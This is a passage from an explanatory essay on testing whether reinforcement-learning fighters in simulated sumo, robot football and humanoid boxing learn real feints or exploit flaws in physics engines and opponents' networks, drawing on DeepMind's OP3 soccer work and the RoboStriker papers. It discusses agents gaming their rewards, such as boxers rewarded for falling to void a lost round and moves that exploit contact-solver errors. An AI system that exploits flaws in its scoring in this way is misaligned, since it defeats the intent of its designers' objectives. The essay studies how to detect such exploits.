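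A classifier of this kind could test a feint more directly than an outside predictor. The experimenter would train it on ordinary bouts to predict the wrestler's next action from the charger's memory, then apply it during the bracing. If it predicts that the wrestler will stand firm, the charger's network contains the false forecast. But the network might not use that forecast to choose its actions, so the classifier can supplement the paired test but not replace it.

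### Fresh opponents

A trick may work only against the opponent the wrestler trained with, so the next step is cross-play, in which the wrestler fights chargers from separate training runs. The experimenter repeats the paired test against each charger and reports the results separately, because an average could hide that the bracing strongly affects one charger and has no effect on the others. Success against only one charger could come from a feint fitted to its habits or from a flaw in its network.

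The experimenter then freezes the wrestler and trains a charger against it. *DeepMind Lab2D* (2020) describes a comparable experiment, in which a new agent learned the best response to opponents with frozen strategies. The game was based on rock-paper-scissors, and players could feint while collecting resources before they confronted each other. In sumo, the new charger should also face ordinary wrestlers during training, because Gleave and colleagues found that training against a single attacker harmed a runner's normal play.

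If the advantage disappears, the charger has learned to ignore the bracing or to wait. The move may still have been a feint, because training against a frozen wrestler that always fakes rewards the charger for not responding. As with Gleave's retrained runner, the experimenter should check what the charger lost by matching it against wrestlers that brace and really stand firm.

If the move survives but wins less often, the charger may still need to respond to the bracing because other wrestlers brace for real, or it may recognise the fake too late to stop. The move may also have a physical advantage that caution can't remove. Repeating the paired test with the retrained charger separates this last possibility from the first two, since a physical advantage would remain when the charger sees the neutral movement. Training may also be incomplete, so the experimenter can check whether the advantage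 is still shrinking as training continues.

When both fighters train, the wrestler may start to alternate between faking a brace and really bracing. This is the best evidence that the movement works as a signal, because a wrestler that exploits a flaw gains nothing by following the movement with a real brace. But fighters can also cycle between tactics during training, so the experimenter should check that individual saved versions of the wrestler do both, and that real bracing helps to keep the charger responding to the movement.

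The experimenter can test that last point by setting the share of honest bracing. Each copy of the charger trains against a wrestler that stands firm after 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its bracing and steps aside after the rest. If the payoffs matched those of the small game with a lean, a charger that learned well would mostly wait at 30% and 50% and mostly charge at 70% and 90%, because charging and waiting do equally well at 57%. That point would be different in a real contest, but charges should still become more common as the bracing becomes more honest. If the charger charges equally often at every share, its response doesn't depend on what the bracing predicts.

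## Repeating the contest in other simulators and on real robots

The tests so far all run in the simulator where the fighters trained, so an error that this simulator always makes would appear in all of them. An experimenter can check whether a trick depends on one engine by running the same policies in a second engine and then on robots.

### Following one move

The experimenter rebuilds the bodies in the second engine with the same masses, joint limits and motor settings, and checks that each fighter can stand and walk before running any bouts. The experimenter keeps the networks frozen because further training could remove the trick or replace it with another.

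A wrestler's overall win rate is a poor measure of how well one move works. Suppose a wrestler sidesteps in 10% of its bouts, winning 70% of those and half of the rest. It wins 52% overall. If it wins only 20% of the sidestep bouts in the second engine and nothing else changes, it still wins 47% overall. The experimenter should therefore count each part of the suspected feint separately and also measure how often ordinary attacks succeed.

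| What becomes rarer after the change | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The wrestler braces | Its own inputs, or the situations in which it braces |
| The opponent charges after the bracing | What the opponent sees, and when |
| The wrestler wins after a charge | Friction, contact and motor strength |
| Ordinary attacks succeed | Balance in general, which reveals little about the trick |

A trick that also works in a second simulator could still depend on an error that both physics engines share or, like box surfing, on something the designers built into the model. Switching simulators can also affect the scoring. In Rho and colleagues' ant fencing, an ant wins when its front foot presses on the opponent's torso with more than 1 newton. If two engines compute contact forces differently, the same thrust could win in one and not in the other.

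Rho and colleagues trained their agents in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, then moved them to MuJoCo, where people steered the ant and the humanoid through mazes and used the ant to push a cube. The average success rate was at least 84% on every task, so the basic movements still worked in MuJoCo. The team didn't repeat the fights there, though. The people steering could correct for a skill that behaved oddly, which a frozen fighting policy might fail to do.

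### DeepMind's football robots

Moving the contest to a real robot changes much more than the contact physics. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023, journal version 2024), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a small humanoid to play football one against one and measured many of these changes. The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motor-driven joints.

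The researchers trained the agent in MuJoCo. It first learned to get up and, separately, to score against an opponent that fell over almost at once. It then combined these skills in matches against earlier copies of itself. The researchers put the finished network on real robots without further training.

To prepare the agent for real robots, the researchers varied the floor's friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.0, added up to 0.5 kg to the torso, shifted the joint angles by up to 2.9 degrees and delayed the inputs by 10 to 50 milliseconds. They also pushed the simulated robot every one to three seconds. Agents trained without these variations and pushes fell every step or two on the real robots and could not score. Because these agents couldn't walk, their failure wouldn't show whether a move learned in simulation, such as a sidestep, could work on a real robot.

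A delay in sensing can help or harm a trick. For example, the sidestep gets easier if the charging wrestler sees its opponent late, but harder if the dodging wrestler sees the charge late.

Noisy sensors can create or hide a signal. The football agent's inputs include the opponent's speed, which the system calculates from successive positions. If measurement error makes two readings taken 25 milliseconds apart differ by 5 mm, a motionless opponent appears to move at 0.2 m/s, about a third of the robot's walking speed.

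The simulated motors delivered exactly the turning force the controller requested. On the real robots, the behaviour was so sensitive to battery charge that each charge gave only 5 to 10 minutes of play. The hip joints also worked loose, and the network often took longer than the allotted 25 milliseconds to choose an action.

A move can fail on a real robot because it leaves little margin for error. Haarnoja and colleagues noticed that their agent often leaned forward as it walked. Leaning made the agent faster but often caused the real robot to fall, so they added a reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. Human sprinters lean forward too, so the falls don't show that the original gait exploited an error in the physics engine.

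The final policy outperformed the robot's scripted controllers at walking, turning and getting up.

| Measure | Scripted, real robot | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 0.73 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.12 m/s |
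| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | not tested | 2.77 m/s | not tested |
| Gets up and scores within 10 s | not tested | 29 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The learned policy walked 181% faster than the scripted controller, turned 302% faster, and got up in 63% less time. Its kick with a run-up was 34% faster than the scripted kick. The real robot walked faster than the simulated one but took 28% longer to get up, so no single correction for the difference between simulation and reality would fit every skill.

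The drop in scoring from 70% to 58% could be due to chance, because with 50 attempts in each setting, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 12-point drop would take about 250 attempts in each setting. A study of a suspect move would need even more bouts if the move is rare.

The turn shows how a suspect move can be tested on a real robot. The agent had learned to spin on the corner of one foot, which in a simulator could easily be a product of unrealistic friction. DeepMind's project web page, *OP3 Soccer Team*, shows the real robot turning 180 degrees this way in two or three steps. The robot turned about 11% more slowly than in simulation but still four times as fast as the scripted controller, so unrealistic friction cannot explain most of the advantage.

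The real robots also blocked shots, stayed between an attacker and their own goal, and shielded the ball with their bodies. In 10 controlled trials on the real pitch, the agent walked around an opponent standing in its way every time and scored in 9. In 10 simulated trials where the opponent started with the ball, the agent always moved between the ball and its own goal first. When the opponent started away from the ball, the agent went straight for the ball.

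None of these experiments tested a feint. The opponents in the controlled tests stood still, so they could not feint or respond to one. The agent receives only its opponent's horizontal position and velocity, so a false run might mislead it, but a lean or a raised leg could do so only by changing those numbers. The agent has no record of the opponent's earlier movements, and Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that adding one could help it respond to opponents more subtly.

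The training opponents may also have given feints little chance to develop. They came from the first quarter of the agent's saved copies, which made training more stable than using all of them. These early copies may have responded too crudely to an opponent's movements for a subtle feint to be worth learning.

Even a well-timed switch would be gradual on this robot. To smooth the motion, the controller mixes 80% of the previous joint command with 20% of the network's new output. If that output suddenly reverses direction, the command is about halfway to the new value after three steps (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), or 75 milliseconds. The filter also suppresses very rapid shaking, which a policy might otherwise use to exploit errors in the contact solver.

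### RoboStriker and its recordings of boxers

Boxing is closer to sumo because the fighters strike each other. Yin and colleagues described their boxing system, RoboStriker, in January 2026 and published a revised paper with a similar title in August. Both versions train a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motor-driven joints, in three stages:

1. A network learns to copy recordings of professional boxers. The January paper lists 46 clips lasting about 14 minutes, which the researchers doubled by mirroring left and right.
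2. Another network, the decoder, learns to produce the same movements from a code of 32 numbers and the current state of the body. The method scales every code to length 1, so all codes lie on the surface of a sphere.
3. A fighting policy learns to choose codes, which the decoder turns into joint movements. It practises on an opponent that stands still, then fights another learning boxer.

In the third stage, the boxer also earns a style reward from a discriminator, a network trained to tell its movements from the recordings. The discriminator aims to give recorded movements a score C of 1 and the agent's movements −1. The style reward is

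max(0, 1 − 0.25(C − 1)²)

A movement that passes for a recording earns 1 and one that the discriminator recognises as the agent's earns 0.

The boxers train with a neural version of fictitious play. Each has one policy that learns to beat the current opponent and a second that imitates the first one's past choices, drawn from a store of up to a million examples. The boxer switches between the two, so its opponent has to cope with old tactics as well as new ones. In both papers, the formula for how often it uses each policy disagrees with the step-by-step algorithm. At the published setting of 0.1, a boxer uses the first policy 90% of the time under the formula but 10% under the algorithm. The difference could affect how long a trick keeps working during training.

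In the tournament, RoboStriker won 68.52% of bouts against boxers trained with fictitious self-play, which draws opponents evenly from past copies, and 76.24% against those trained with naive self-play, which uses only the latest copy. It won every bout against boxers that learned to control their joints directly, without the decoder or the style reward. In August, Yin and colleagues added boxers that controlled their joints directly but were trained with the style reward, and RoboStriker won 92.50% of bouts against them. This helps separate the effect of the decoder from that of the style reward, since the earlier comparison had removed both.

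| | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bouts per pairing | "averaged over 20 bouts" | 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts |
| Physics varied in training | Friction, masses, motor gains | Contact materials, joint readings, torso balance, pushes |
| Claim about equilibrium | Training will converge to an approximate one | The result can be interpreted as an approximate one |
| Evidence from hardware | Pictures of real robots | Pictures and a description of the set-up |
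| Win rates on hardware | None | None |

Twenty bouts can only give win rates in steps of five percentage points, so a figure like 68.52% cannot come from the twenty bouts described in the January paper. The August paper describes 81,920 bouts per pairing, which would put the sampling error below 0.2 points. That error applies only to these trained boxers, and another training run could produce a different gap. The two papers list different physics variations, but every win rate that appears in both matches to two decimal places, so the August paper probably reprints the January results.

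The win rates measure how well a boxer stays upright more than how well it boxes. A bout ends when any part of a boxer other than its feet touches the ground, so a clumsy push can decide it even if the other boxer punches more skilfully. A better measure of boxing is the share of attacks that land, which was 68.5% for RoboStriker and 42% for fictitious self-play when both faced the naive boxer. The threshold for landing is low, though, since any punch with a contact force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, counts.

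Yin and colleagues tested their policies on two G1 robots in a room with motion-capture cameras, which tracked markers on each robot's pelvis. The policies ran on the robots' own processors 50 times a second. The robots threw punches and made contact while staying stable, but the paper does not report how many bouts the robots fought, how often they fell or which moves worked. The researchers also show pictures from MuJoCo of boxers trained in Isaac Lab, so they may have run the policies in a second engine, but they give no win rates from it.

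Neither paper mentions feints. The January paper claims that "slip-and-counter" tactics emerged, in which a boxer dodges a punch and then hits back. This is evasion rather than a feint unless the boxer did something to draw the punch. The evidence is a visual check of simulated bouts, without counts of slips, counters or the opponent's responses.

In simulation, a boxer's policy could detect a fake punch because it receives the positions of the opponent's fists relative to the boxer's own torso. The August paper explains how the real robots located the torso they were aiming at, but not how they located the opponent's fists. If the robots received fist positions that were late or inaccurate, a fake that worked in simulation could fail for that reason alone.

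### Boxing without human recordings

In work published in September 2026, Rho and colleagues trained boxing agents without human recordings, which makes them a useful comparison. The agents controlled a simulated G1 with 23 joints and did not fight on real robots. Their backward lean before a strong punch would be a good move to test on hardware.

Their controller also commits a boxer to each choice, regardless of momentum. The boxer picks one of six skills, such as guarding or punching, and keeps it for ten control steps, or a third of a second. An opponent could fake a punch, wait for the guard to go up, and attack elsewhere before the boxer can choose again. This advantage would carry over to a real robot because it comes from the policy's timing, but it might disappear against a boxer that can choose a new skill at every step.

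The scoring also gives a boxer that is far behind a reason to fall over. A boxer that loses on points at the end of a round gets −30, but one that falls voids the round and gets only −3. If a boxer learned to fall for this reason, a real robot following the same policy might do the same. Rho and colleagues do not report whether any boxer did.

Apart from these two studies and the ants, none of the recent work described here includes sumo, fencing or boxing agents that would help settle the question.

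### Whether human-like movement removes exploits

Limiting agents to human-like movement removes some strange ways of winning. Without pre-trained skills, Haarnoja and colleagues' agents learned to roll to the ball and knock it into the goal with a leg. A limit on movement would prevent this, even though rolling may not depend on an error in the simulator's physics. Such a limit can therefore remove odd but legitimate solutions along with exploits.

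The decoder alone did not keep RoboStriker's movements human-like. When Yin and colleagues removed the style reward but kept the decoder, the boxers dropped their guard and took up unnatural postures. The style reward is also small compared with the reward for a hit. Under the January weights, a clean hit adds 40 points and a perfectly human-like time step adds 0.2, so one extra hit makes up for 200 steps, or four seconds, without any style reward.

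An exploit can look natural. The discriminator checks the rotation and speed of the joints and how fast the body turns, but not the forces between bodies, how deeply they overlap or whether a planted foot slides. A simulated boxer could therefore throw a natural-looking jab while its feet grip the floor better than any real shoe would.

RoboStriker's scoring might encourage such an exploit. In the January paper, the competitive stage rewards the contact force on the opponent's torso minus the force on the boxer's own. If the formula takes force in newtons, an error that produced an extra 500 newtons for one time step would add 120 points (0.8 × 0.3 × 500), as much as three clean hits. The boxing agents of Rho and colleagues are less exposed because their damage depends on the glove's closing speed, and the formula ignores any speed above 12 m/s.

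Human-like movement therefore probably makes physics exploits rarer, but it also makes the remaining ones harder to see on video, because every fighter looks like a competent boxer. Logs of energy, momentum and overlap then become more important for detecting them.

Training on recorded human movement makes video of a bout weaker evidence that an agent learned to feint. RoboStriker's recordings include strikes, defence and footwork by professionals. If a recorded boxer pulled a punch short to draw a guard, the agent could reproduce the movement without having learned to exploit the opponent's response. The 2017 wrestlers had no human movements to copy, so a fake in their bouts could not have come from imitating people.

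### What a win on a robot leaves open

If a real robot braces and this prompts its opponent to charge out of the ring, the advantage cannot exist only in the simulator. The racing drones' block also worked outside the simulator, where it forced a real drone into a gate. The simulator may still have exaggerated how well a move works, so success rates on hardware also matter.

A policy exploit can survive the same test because the flaw is in the opponent's network, which the experimenter copies onto the robot. In simulation, a runner fell over beside a blocker lying on the ground. If a real robot's sensors gave the runner's network similar inputs, the network might send the robot's legs the same bad commands and make it fall. The fall would be real even though the blocker had not feinted.

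Telling a feint from an exploit on hardware requires the same tests as in simulation. The football robots are well suited to these tests because they receive their opponent's position from cameras over a wireless network. An experimenter could replace that position data with a recording of a neutral movement during the suspected feint, without altering either policy.

Nobody can restore a real bout to the exact same starting state, so the experimenter would have to hide the signal in a random half of the bouts and compare the two groups. If the true win rates were 60% with the signal visible and 45% with it hidden, a reliable test would need about 170 bouts in each group. At ten seconds a bout, all of the roughly 340 bouts would take just under an hour of fighting, and robots like DeepMind's would need six to twelve battery charges.
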